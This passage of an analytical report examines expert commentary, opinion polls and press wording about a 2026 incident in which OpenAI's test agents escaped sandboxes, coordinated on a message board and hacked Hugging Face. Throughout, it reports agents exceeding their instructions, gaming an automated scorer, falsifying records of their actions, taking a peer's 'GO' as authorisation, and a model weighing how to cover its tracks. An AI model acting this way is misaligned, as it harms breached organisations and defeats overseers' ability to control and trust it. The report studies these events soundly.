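An expert can attribute the behaviour to training and still be alarmed by it. Alexander and Catalini give much the same account, in which companies reward a system for passing tests and get one that tries very hard to pass. Catalini adds that the agents had no evil intent, and Alexander never claimed otherwise. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argues in NYU's *What Went Wrong* that models pursue a goal by any available means unless their training prevents it, and that competition discourages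 any one company from adding safety controls alone. If Cappos and Catalini are right about competition, there is reason to expect more incidents.

Newport and Alexander disagree about one matter of fact. Newport compares a long run of model-generated steps to a game of telephone, which almost certainly ends with a garbled version of the original goal. Garbling should leave different agents with different goals, but nearly all the agents whose reasons the investigators classified were focused on the scorer. Salvaggio's explanation, that the agents repeated a mistake, and Alexander's, that they had an excessive drive to succeed, both fit that pattern better than Newport's.

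Experts also disagree about the agents' written reasoning. Newport cites studies in which models invented plausible reasons unrelated to how they had reached an answer, and he suspects that the alarming passages came from science fiction in the training data. Both points are good reasons not to read malice into the passages. But Newport also explains that writing out its reasoning lets a model store intermediate results and use them later. If so, the text can influence what the model does.

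Rao cites an example from OpenAI's report in which one agent recognised that attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first wrote that authorisation had arrived and carried on. Rao suggests changing only such text to see whether the agent's actions change. Alexander cites a different kind of evidence, from a test in which Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The model had come across an answer key, and the translation showed it considering how to cover its tracks. Such translations can be wrong, but they don't depend on what the model wrote.

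Other sceptics found the episode banal. Marcus quotes the investor Jared Kubin, who laughed at the word "civilizations" and said that agents had merely written text files and folder names to a shared drive. Rao answers that ants find their way by chemical trails, and that simple chemistry doesn't make the colony's organisation simple.

Both camps made factual mistakes that suited their views. Newport first described the "swarm" as a standard technique in which one program hands parts of a task to helpers. Readers objected that hundreds of independent agents had found one another, and Newport added a correction on September 1. Patel had written that public evidence was consistent with the agents having copied their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), though he doubted they had. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon replied that the machines the agents took over were separate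 from those with access to the weights, and Patel deferred to him.

### What successful prediction justifies

Goedecke defends describing the agents in human terms on practical grounds. Someone who thinks of them as roughly human-like can readily explain why some let others persuade them to make sacrifices, why planners and workers emerged, and why a few agents argued or refused. Thinking of them as programs requires a new theory for each of these behaviors. Like Dennett's intentional stance, this approach doesn't require the agents to have feelings. People also say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company is conscious.

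Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel research the essay but took no part in the investigation, takes a similar view. He told Axios, in *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, that the agents aren't human but that it is extremely hard to describe the incident without anthropomorphic language. He compared earlier cheating to students looking at an answer sheet, and this incident to a whole class secretly trying to break into the teacher's office to rewrite their answers.

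Goedecke's examples are mostly explanations after the fact, which are easier to produce than predictions. He says that people who expected human-like AI had predicted as early as 2009 that agents would cooperate and sacrifice themselves, but OpenAI could hardly have used such a general expectation to predict what its agents would do in July.

Comparing the agents to people was also misleading. Shortly before the reports came out, Patel interviewed Ryan Greenblatt, another of the investigators, and doubted that agents would start a conspiracy to pass a test, that agents with different tasks would join it, or that none of them would report it. Those doubts would be sensible about people. A thousand employees would probably include somebody who told a manager, but no agent alerted a human. Assuming that the agents wanted to pass the test would have predicted more of their behaviour than assuming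 that they were like people.

In *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means*, Cheung accepts using human words to predict what an AI system does, but warns against "strong" anthropomorphism, which treats the system as human in every respect. Strong anthropomorphism can make people complacent as well as frightened. For example, they may reason that an AI won't go to great lengths for a silly test because no human would.

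If we can predict an agent's behavior by assuming it wanted to pass, that justifies saying it wanted to, but not that it longed to, because assuming longing would not change the predictions.

Avoiding human terms for AI has risks too. Hurley quotes Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warning that people who see these systems only as tools will underestimate how active and intelligent they are. OpenAI may have made this mistake in early July, when it failed to grasp the significance of the message board.

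### Attributed agency against alarm

The table sorts commentators by what they wrote about the incidents. "Agency" means describing the agents as having goals or making plans. "Alarm" means treating the incidents as a sign of serious danger, whoever is to blame.

| | More alarmed | Less alarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Attribute agency** | Cotra: hidden operations inside AI companies<br>Patel: models that manipulate their successors' training<br>Alexander: goals that training instils<br>Mallen: more organised cheating | Goedecke: human-like agents, with the company still at fault |
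| **Deny or play down agency** | Seth: lax testing and confusion about consciousness<br>Catalini: a race that discourages security<br>Salvaggio: people giving up control and responsibility<br>Newport, later posts: powerful tools with no supervision | Newport, July: little for the public to worry about<br>Kubin: basic errors in file permissions |

Some of these placements are debatable. Mallen described cheating as getting worse but did not say how worried he was, and Goedecke's post was about language, so he may be more worried than he sounds there. Soares is clearly alarmed, but in his remark to the press he did not say whether the agents had goals. Rao accepts that the agents planned and organised but takes no clear position on how dangerous that is.

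The lower left cell is the best evidence that people can be alarmed by a system without attributing agency to it. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) gives the historical example of the Morris worm; people did not need to think the worm had a mind to be alarmed by it. A graduate student released the small self-copying program in 1988, and within a day it had infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

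Newport's reactions show the same pattern over time. In July he told readers that nothing fundamentally surprising or scary had happened. A few weeks later, after more companies had disclosed incidents, his opinion of the agents' minds had not changed, but he called such systems "a really bad idea" and their operators spectacularly negligent.

Whether these commentators see agency in the AI seems to affect what they fear more than how much they fear it. Those in the top row mostly worry about what later systems will try to do, while those in the bottom row mostly worry about what companies will carelessly let those systems do. These dozen commentators are not a representative sample, though, because they chose to write about a dramatic event, and people who felt no alarm had less reason to do so.

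### Whether mind perception explains the split

No study seems to have measured both how much experts see AI systems as having minds and how they react to these incidents. Any claim that experts disagree because they differ in how much mind they see in AI is therefore an inference from studies of lay people, most of whom were judging invented stories. Even among lay people, seeing a mind in the AI had a small effect on alarm in the experiments with the office assistant Corion.

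*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, provides the closest evidence on how experts interpreted the incidents. It found that one group saw AI as a controllable tool and another saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Experts who expected AI systems to remain tools without goals also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, and they knew less about safety research. This fits the mind perception explanation, but the survey came before the incidents and asked mostly about future AI. Reading about safety might lead experts to see AI as an agent, or experts who already see it that way might be more likely to read about safety.

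**Prior views on AI risk** probably explain much of the alarm. Soares's reaction was predictable from the title of his book. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) recorded that some experts already found a loss of control implausible and others likely, and that they had no agreed method for settling the question. Rao describes how such views can survive contrary evidence. The agents were wrong about the scorer, but one commentator still took the mistake as a sign of sophisticated reasoning, because a well-designed test would have had such a scorer. Prior views can't explain everything, though. Patel had argued against Greenblatt's account of how AI might take over, but changed his mind after reading the reports.

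Experts' professional training explains what they noticed better than it explains which side they took. Seth, who studies consciousness, objected to talk of feelings, while Catalini, an economist, wrote about incentives. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, saw a failure of basic engineering. But Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who like Shevlin is a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wanted researchers to drop words like "self-sacrificing". Kasirzadeh also co-wrote the account of AI agency as a matter of degree, so her objection to the vocabulary doesn't mean she denies that the systems are agents.

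Experts' training may not remove the impulse to see agency in AI. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) proposes that fluent, responsive language triggers this impulse whatever people believe about the system, because until recently only living beings produced such language. If correct, this hypothesis would help explain why sceptics use the language they criticise. Newport wrote that OpenAI's system "tried to ace a cybersecurity test", and Salvaggio described the model finding a flaw and using it to smuggle text. But they may simply have found such verbs convenient, which was Mallen's point.

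**Commercial interest** is harder to assess because people have used it to explain opposite choices of words. Khlaaf called talk of autonomy a "convenient framing" that lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its models look powerful. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said investors hear OpenAI's stories of danger as stories of power. Yet Hurley reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, insists the technology is a tool, which could also be convenient for someone selling it. Hurley concludes that a person's employer does not predict their position, citing disagreements inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But a few exceptions can't rule out a tendency, and Hurley found more agreement at Anthropic.

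The investor Chamath Palihapitiya suspected a political motive. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used* (2026), he called Patel's essay "extremely meticulous" but predicted that people would use it to "shut down open source". He expected them to argue that if companies can't control their own closed models, models that anyone can download must be worse. Restrictions would benefit companies that sell closed models, but how people use the story has no bearing on whether it is true. Rao notes that the incident could equally support the case for open models, because defenders can run them themselves when a commercial model's safeguards get in the way of an investigation.

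Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the experts were asking different questions. Seth was mainly asking whether the agents feel anything, Goedecke how to predict them, Khlaaf who is responsible, and Soares what to do next. One person could believe without contradiction that the agents felt nothing, that they pursued a goal, that OpenAI was negligent, and that smarter models would be more dangerous.

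The experts still disagree about whether better engineering would be enough. Khlaaf says basic practices could have prevented the incident entirely, whereas Soares wants companies to stop making models smarter. Rao proposes an experiment that bears on part of this dispute: correct OpenAI's security mistakes, give many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe place to leave messages, and see whether they organise themselves again. If they do, he writes, "bad security explained the escape but not the swarm". The experiment would not show whether more capable agents could break out of a well-secured test.

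## Opinion polls after the incidents

The people who wrote about the attack on Hugging Face chose to do so, and many had read the technical reports. Pollsters surveyed the general public, most of whom had probably seen little more than headlines.

### Whom the British public holds responsible

In August 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests, the polling company YouGov asked the British public who bore the most responsibility for "incidents like this".

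| Most responsible | Share of the public |
|---|---|
| The company that built and deployed the AI system | 56% |
| The individual researchers or engineers | 14% |
| Government or regulators | 8% |
| The company whose systems were breached | 7% |
| Don't know | 14% |

In every age group, respondents most often named the company that built the system (55 to 58%). People over 65 were more likely than the younger groups to name the individual researchers or engineers (21%, against 10 to 14%).

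These answers add up to 99%, so either YouGov didn't offer the AI itself as an answer or almost nobody chose it. The first is more likely, because people in several experiments gave a machine a good deal of the blame when researchers offered that option.

Without the AI on the list, people with different opinions can give the same answer. Someone who thinks it makes no sense to blame software will name the company, and so will someone who blames the AI but blames the company more. Someone who blames the AI most may well name the company too, because the AI isn't an option. The 56% could contain any mixture of these three groups.

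Adding the AI to the list would solve only part of this problem, because the question records only each person's first choice. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiment blamed the AI heavily and its developer even more. If asked only who was most responsible, many of them would presumably have named the developer, and the researchers would not have learned how much they also blamed the AI. The poll is therefore compatible with the experiments in which people put much of the blame on an AI. Its top answer also matches several of those experiments, in which participants blamed the company or the developers more than the AI.

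YouGov's question, like the second round of the mock-jury experiment, didn't let people assign fault to the AI. In that round, many jurors assigned more fault to the user or the victim. Few Britons named the victim, but the poll can't show whether leaving out the AI shifted blame to others, because nobody answered the question with the AI included. There was also no ordinary user to blame. OpenAI had built the agents and was running them itself, so its engineers were the individuals closest to the incident, and YouGov could reasonably describe one company as having "built and deployed" the system. The answers might be quite different for an office assistant that one company builds and another connects to a shared drive.

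YouGov also asked which rules should be in place to prevent such incidents, and respondents could evidently choose more than one. Legal liability for companies whose AI does damage had the most support (64%), followed by stricter government regulation of testing (61%). Fewer people supported independent audits before deployment (42%) or self-regulation and voluntary codes (24%). People can support any of these rules whether they think the agents schemed or malfunctioned.

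### What Americans say they fear

American pollsters asked more about fear than about blame. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

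People can want human control without imagining an AI that has plans of its own. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press brought up the robots in *Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Others may simply want a person to make important decisions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten people surveyed would let AI make the final decision about hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. In March, months before the attack, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 81% wanted both an AI and a human involved in reading medical scans, even if the AI was proven to be more accurate.

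Two September polls asked more directly about AI as an actor. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though they would rather slow development than stop it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The two results are compatible, because someone can worry about both and still think that people are the greater danger.

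The same Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The answers to the other question limit how many of them can have meant machines with hostile aims. Only 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents, so at least 40% of Americans were concerned about human survival but did not consider autonomous agents the bigger worry. Some of them may have been thinking of a terrorist or a government using an AI system.

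The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that when voters are asked whether economic disruption or AI falling out of human control worries them more, they lean towards economic disruption.

People who say they fear extinction may not give it much thought. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from just before the summer's incidents. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Perhaps those who thought extinction likely also thought it was far away or that they could do nothing about it. Or they may have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered, as people seem to do when asked about conscious machines.

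### Whether the incidents changed opinion

A high level of worry in September can't be attributed to the incidents without comparable poll answers from before and after July 21, when OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on the best-designed survey, in which 1,241 Americans answered the same questions in February or March and again between June 16 and July 19. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but nobody outside the companies knew whose AI was behind it until two days after the survey ended. The second wave is therefore almost entirely a baseline.

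In the second wave, 68% of respondents already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, up 2.5 points since the spring (with a confidence interval from about −2 to +7 points). The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country had, if anything, fallen slightly, from 42% to 39%. But opposition to new data centres in people's own area had risen from 49% to 61%. Some attitudes connected with AI were changing fast before anyone had heard of OpenAI's escaped agents, so a change between spring and autumn on some other question could have had nothing to do with the agents.

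Pollsters have repeated a few other questions. In the table, the second row compares two organisations that worded the question differently.

| Opinion | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| AI is advancing or developing too quickly (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63% (February 2026) | 64% (September 2026) |
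| I am angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (July 2026) |
| I have confidence in AI to act in the public interest (Rutgers) | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% (July 2026) |

Anger rose most clearly, but over more than a year and a half, nearly all of it before the attack. Answers to questions that pollsters repeated only months apart show almost no change. Most of the increase in Quinnipiac's first row also came earlier. According to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), the March figure of 55% was 11 points higher than in April 2025.

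The shares who said AI was moving too quickly, 63% in February and 64% in September, are poor evidence that opinion stood still, because the two polls differed in how many people they recorded as unsure. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 16% were not sure in February, while the AP-NORC answers from September leave almost no room for unsure people. Among those who gave an opinion, the share who thought AI was moving too quickly was 75% in February and 65% in September. This difference probably reflects the format more than a real fall, since people who are unsure may choose "about right" when they have to pick an answer.

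There are some signs that concern about AI has increased. *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in a September poll with Ipsos thought AI was having a negative effect on society. This was the highest figure since the question was first asked in March, but only 3 points above August. If the August poll was about as large, chance could easily explain a difference of up to about 4 points. Both polls took place after OpenAI's announcement, so the increase between them came too late to be an immediate reaction to it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a faster change, based on a poll from the same month.

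Average opinion can stay flat while groups move in opposite directions. Rutgers found that Democrats' confidence in AI fell from 56% to 44% between late 2024 and summer 2026, while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that this worry rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, moving from 45% to 44%.

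The parties may have moved apart even over the summer. In a YouGov poll (2026) from around the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll four months later, the figures were 76% and 54%. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if Republicans did become less worried during a summer of AI break-ins, the agents' behaviour can't explain it, though President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development might.

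Several other events could also have changed opinion between July and the autumn polls:

- Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed their own incidents. The Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland notes that Anthropic found its first three by going back over 141,006 test runs after the Hugging Face attack.
- A researcher left Anthropic in September over concerns that AI could eventually threaten human existence.
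- Leaders of major AI companies called for slower development. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed this news, and 55% thought a slowdown would be good.
- Data centres became an issue in the midterm elections.

Worries about AI's effect on jobs had been growing for longer. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose by 13 points.

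The Rutgers survey may make it possible to isolate the effect of the first disclosure, because its 5,154 participants answered between July 5 and August 1. Researchers could compare those who answered just before July 21 with those who answered just after, when few of the later events had happened. However, the online sample was not randomly selected, and people who respond early to a survey may differ from those who respond late.

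Current evidence suggests that the incidents did not cause a large, general turn against AI in the United States. They may well have had a smaller effect, or a large effect on opinions that pollsters did not measure both before and after. The question Quinnipiac repeated is about people's day-to-day lives, which an attack on another company's servers barely affects. Such an attack is most likely to change answers to questions about AI acting on its own, but pollsters do not seem to have asked the same questions in the spring.

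### Fearing the machine and distrusting its maker

The Quinnipiac figures suggest little trade-off between treating AI as a dangerous actor and holding companies to account. If there were one, those who feared AI most should be easier on the companies. But in the same poll, 73% of Americans were concerned about human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so at least 47% must have been in both groups. Making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if it slowed development, had the support of 86%, so at least 59% supported this and were also concerned about survival.

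Distrusting a company's leaders differs somewhat from blaming the company for a particular event. The Reuters/Ipsos poll comes closer to measuring blame, since 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Only the British poll measured blame after an actual break-in, and YouGov's published findings don't relate people's answers to how afraid they were. Britons had recently heard about systems breaking out of tests, which YouGov's article called "rogue AI outbreaks". Even if such reports made the AI look like an independent culprit, most people still blamed the company.

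These polls give much weaker evidence on whether the people who attribute more agency to AI are the ones who fear it. Pollsters attribute agency to AI in the question itself when they ask about "autonomous AI agents" or models that "act on their own". A person who answers yes may picture a system that works out a plan and hides it, or a faulty program that nobody can switch off. Both are frightening, but only the first involves much perceived agency. Party differences can't replace a direct measure of perceived agency, because Democrats and Republicans disagree about regulation, business and the president, and possibly also about what AI can do.

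A poll could test the connection by asking the same people how much they think the agents in a particular incident could plan and control themselves, how worried they are, and how much they blame the AI, its developer and everyone else involved. The questions would have to be about those agents rather than AI in general, because mock jurors' opinions of everyday chatbots hardly predicted whom they blamed. To test whether perceived agency causes the fear, pollsters would also have to give randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same incident, as researchers do when they test public messages.

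## How to describe an incident to the public

Many people know the attack on Hugging Face only from headlines. CNBC wrote that OpenAI's models "broke out of training environment", and ABC7 wrote that its technology "acted on its own", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Both headlines describe what the models did but leave out how OpenAI had set up the test. Writers can mislead readers by implying more or less agency than the evidence supports. Most critics have worried about writers implying too much, and they object mainly to the word "rogue".

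### "Rogue" and who gets the blame

Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a Bavarian media lab, told Straight Arrow that talk of an AI going rogue amounts to the company saying "it's not us to blame, it's the model". In *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) makes the same complaint about "escape", which makes a model sound like a prisoner, and "hallucinate", which makes a malfunction sound like an illness. Ahmed also cites Kate Crawford, an AI researcher at the University of Southern California, who uses the term "accountability laundering" for the way the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each blame someone else.

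These critics object partly that "rogue" is inaccurate. Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, argues that people use the word for unexpected actions that nobody had restricted. Higgins was writing about later incidents involving government databases, and the objection doesn't fit the attack on Hugging Face, which the agents' instructions ruled out. "Rogue" is correct if it means only that the agents exceeded their instructions, but many readers will also take it to mean rebellion or malice, and investigators found no sign of either among the agents' reasons for joining the attack. "Escaped" has a similar problem. The agents did get out of their sandboxes, but they did it to pass a test rather than to be free.

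Ahmed quotes Anil Seth as saying that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Seth was probably referring to Anthropic's own hacking tests. His comment would not fit the next case Ahmed describes, in which an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer. The UK's AI Security Institute said the agent did this "without specific prompting".

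The evidence that words like "rogue" protect companies is weak. In most experiments, when people blamed a machine more, they still blamed the people behind it about as much. Most Britons held the company responsible even after months of headlines about rogue AI. The companies also didn't use "rogue" in the statements that Straight Arrow quotes. Hugging Face wrote of "an autonomous AI agent system", and OpenAI acknowledged that it had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths".

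A company could also benefit if reporters focus on what the agent wanted, because they may never ask who approved the test. The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and thought the press was neglecting how poorly OpenAI had isolated and monitored its tests. But frightening stories about a product can also turn people against its maker. Klingebiel thinks AI companies provoked the protests against data centres by talking this way.

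### The Associated Press guidance

On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press, whose stylebook many newsrooms follow, posted that "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand". It told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics and instead explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect (Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*).

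AP has given similar advice since the first version of its AI guidance in August 2023, which discouraged human characteristics and gendered pronouns and reminded journalists that people with aims and biases build these systems (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). AP does accept some language of agency. According to Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, the May edition describes AI agents as systems designed to "act autonomously" for a person or institution, and advises writers to explain the specific use.

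Landymore quotes objections to the September post from people at three AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving, and said that people routinely use such words without meaning them literally. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AI systems clearly think, and that any definition of thinking that excludes a system that solves famous mathematical problems must be wrong.

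Shevlin's example is weaker than the general point. Readers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, but they could easily take "the model wanted to escape" as a finding. Still, AP did put four quite different verbs into one sentence. "Feel" is about experience, while "want", "think" and "understand" are mostly about agency, and these incidents provide much better evidence of agency than of experience. An editor can ask reporters to avoid all four words because readers may take them too literally, without claiming that no AI system feels, wants, thinks or understands.

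In October, Anika Collier Navaroli answered a reader's question about the guidance in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*. Navaroli described a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi after learning on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say the child had escaped containment. The story is a good joke about hype, but the child had, in Navaroli's words, "a ton of motivation", so the comparison doesn't show that the agents lacked goals.

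Navaroli advises journalists to ask experts, such as colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science, and to read critics such as Eryk Salvaggio and the linguist Emily Bender. Journalists covering a containment incident should also talk to someone who has read the logs, since a person with only general knowledge of language models would not have known that the agents were trying to trick a scorer.

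Bender and Nanna Inie give more detailed advice in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026). They recommend describing what people build or use a system to do, and making people rather than systems the ones who act. They accept that the results can be longer and clumsier. This works well for most office software. For July's attack, following it strictly would give "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face", which puts responsibility in the right place but suggests that somebody at OpenAI decided to do it. Matthew Kenney, who opposes anthropomorphism because it shifts blame from the company, wrote in a post reproduced by Hurley that "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF". This is closer to the facts because it describes both what the company did and what the system did.

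### What mechanical wording can leave out

A newspaper could accurately report that a bug let a test program reach the internet without telling readers that the agents kept going for days, that hundreds of them shared what they found, or that some falsified records of their actions. These facts matter for safety because they affect whether fixing the bug is enough.

OpenAI did roughly this in early July, and agents built a new message board the day after the tests resumed. The UK institute's replays are more careful evidence for the same point. Claude Mythos 5 attacked again when researchers reran the scenario, which a single bug would not explain.

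Goedecke and others conclude that human-like descriptions are safer. An OpenAI researcher known as Roon, also quoted by Hurley, admits that these descriptions produce some bad abstractions, but thinks picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future than avoiding human-like language at all costs. That goes further than the evidence supports, since comparing these agents to people also led to wrong predictions.

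A mechanical explanation can also predict that behaviour will recur, if it covers how the model was trained. In Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio explains that companies give models questions with checkable answers and reward the text that leads to correct ones. The model then approaches every task as though there were a right answer to find, even when there isn't. Someone who accepts this should expect more trouble whenever a similarly trained model is given another impossible task. Words like "glitch" mislead because they suggest a one-off event, not because they are mechanical.

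Salvaggio uses the phrase "the system from nowhere" for accounts that leave out the people who design and run a system. He is criticizing talk of rogue AI, but the phrase applies equally to "a configuration error occurred", which also gives the reader no one to question.

Saying too much causes different problems. Andy Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, wrote of agents "throwing their digital bodies against electric wires" to help the collective. Readers might conclude that the agents suffered, or were brave, and nobody has evidence of either. Davis warns in *AI needs a new vocabulary* that human terms can also exaggerate the threat. The experiments with the office assistant Corion suggest that this effect is real but small, at least when nobody gets hurt. A bigger problem may be that people look for the wrong remedy. Readers who think the agents rebelled may ask how to make them loyal and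 forget that OpenAI gave the agents tests they could not pass.

Whether it is worse to say too much or too little about the AI agents depends on the reader. Saying too little is more dangerous when the reader is an engineer deciding whether to restart a test. Saying too much about the agents and too little about the company may do more harm when the reader is an official deciding whom to question.

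### A message that frightened both sides

Campaigners also use descriptions of incidents to make the public care more about an issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that greater public concern can change policy, citing campaigns on civil rights, climate and guns. Soon after the attack on Hugging Face, campaigners were using it for this purpose.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, people move a dial or on-screen slider while they listen, to show how they feel about each line. Engagious, a firm that tests messages for clients, runs its tests online, so one group can include people from several regions.

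The message began with familiar problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children. It went on to future catastrophes and ended with six proposed rules, including government tests of AI systems and a "kill switch". In July, the reason given for worrying about catastrophe was that AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

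In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of an OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, hacked others and engaged in deception. It reports that the new message had "a sizable persuasive effect" and worked with both liberal and conservative men and women. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Conservatives became grudgingly willing to accept regulation, though they preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them.

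A real event could plausibly persuade people who distrust the executives warning them, but we can't tell from the two rounds how much of the change came from the story. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, which scored much better, and two weeks or more of news had passed between rounds. The published summary gives no group sizes or scores, so readers can't judge whether the rounds differed more than focus groups usually do.

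Engagious also did not compare two accounts of the attack. Everyone in August heard the agentive one, so a drier account might have worked just as well. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so these references can't be confidently attributed to the agentive wording. The last group met six days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so no participants heard that the agents had mainly been trying to trick a scorer.

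Engagious doesn't say who paid for the work. It calls the message in favour of regulation the "pro-safety script" and the message against it the "opposition script", which suggests the client wanted regulation. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but the aim was to find a persuasive message, and a message can persuade people without helping them understand what happened. Focus groups are good for finding out which arguments people find silly and what words they use themselves, but they can't establish how many Americans would react the same way or whether the horror lasts.

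In July, before Engagious added the attack to the script, participants supported the six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This makes the story look less necessary to the campaign.

### One incident in three versions

The reports below are invented, but they use the published facts about the attack. The agentive one makes the AI the doer throughout:

> OpenAI's AI agents went rogue in July. They escaped from a test, plotted on a secret message board and hacked the AI company Hugging Face so they could cheat. They knew they had no permission, and some faked records to hide what they had done.

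"They knew" is an overstatement, because investigators can't tell how many of the agents recognised the limit. Readers will probably blame these agents more than they would blame a malfunctioning system, but mainly because of what happened, not how it is described. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI much more when it chose the criminal method itself, whereas Petersen and Almor mostly changed the wording of their "Dr. AI" story, and average ratings hardly moved. Readers who rate each party separately will probably blame OpenAI about as much either way, but OpenAI's share may fall if they have to divide 100% of the blame. Neither pair of researchers tested the words "rogue" or "escaped", or used a real company that readers might already dislike.

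The mechanical report treats the same events as a technical failure:

> In July, a security flaw in an OpenAI test let experimental software connect to the internet. The software then ran unauthorised commands on servers at the AI company Hugging Face and copied some files. Hugging Face has since cut off the access.

This description should reduce blame on the agents, since it doesn't mention that they chose anything. It probably won't protect OpenAI much, because Sullivan and Fosso Wamba's participants blamed the people behind a robot about as much for a fatal malfunction as for an intentional killing. The greater danger, though this is an inference, is that readers will think the matter is closed. These experiments measured blame, not whether people expected the machine to do it again.

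The fullest report gives the behaviour, the conditions and the limits of what anyone knows about motive:

> AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, although their instructions allowed only one way of passing the test. About 700 agents took part over several days. They used stolen login details and divided up the work, and some falsified records of their actions. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards and set many tasks that were impossible. Its staff had seen an agent using a message board in May, but managers did not grasp the board's importance in time. Investigators think that most of the agents were mainly trying to trick the test's automated scorer. They base this on text the agents wrote as they worked, which may not show what caused the behaviour.

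Carro and Lagnado's fourth study suggests that readers can take in both an AI's intention and its developer's negligence when a report describes both. Participants who read about an AI that chose to rob a bank and a developer that had not tested it properly blamed both heavily. However, that story stated the AI's intention as a fact. Readers who learn that the motive is uncertain might blame the AI less, or they might assume a motive that fits what they already believed, as Alicke's theory predicts.

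This report is also about three times as long as the others, and most people will see only its headline. "AI agents hacked Hugging Face in OpenAI test with some safeguards off" would fit on a phone screen. It includes the action, the company and one of the company's decisions, with no guess about motive.

### Practices for writers

In the table, "tested" means an experiment measured how people responded to that kind of information. "Inferred" means the practice follows from what happened in the incidents or from a related experiment.

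| Practice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
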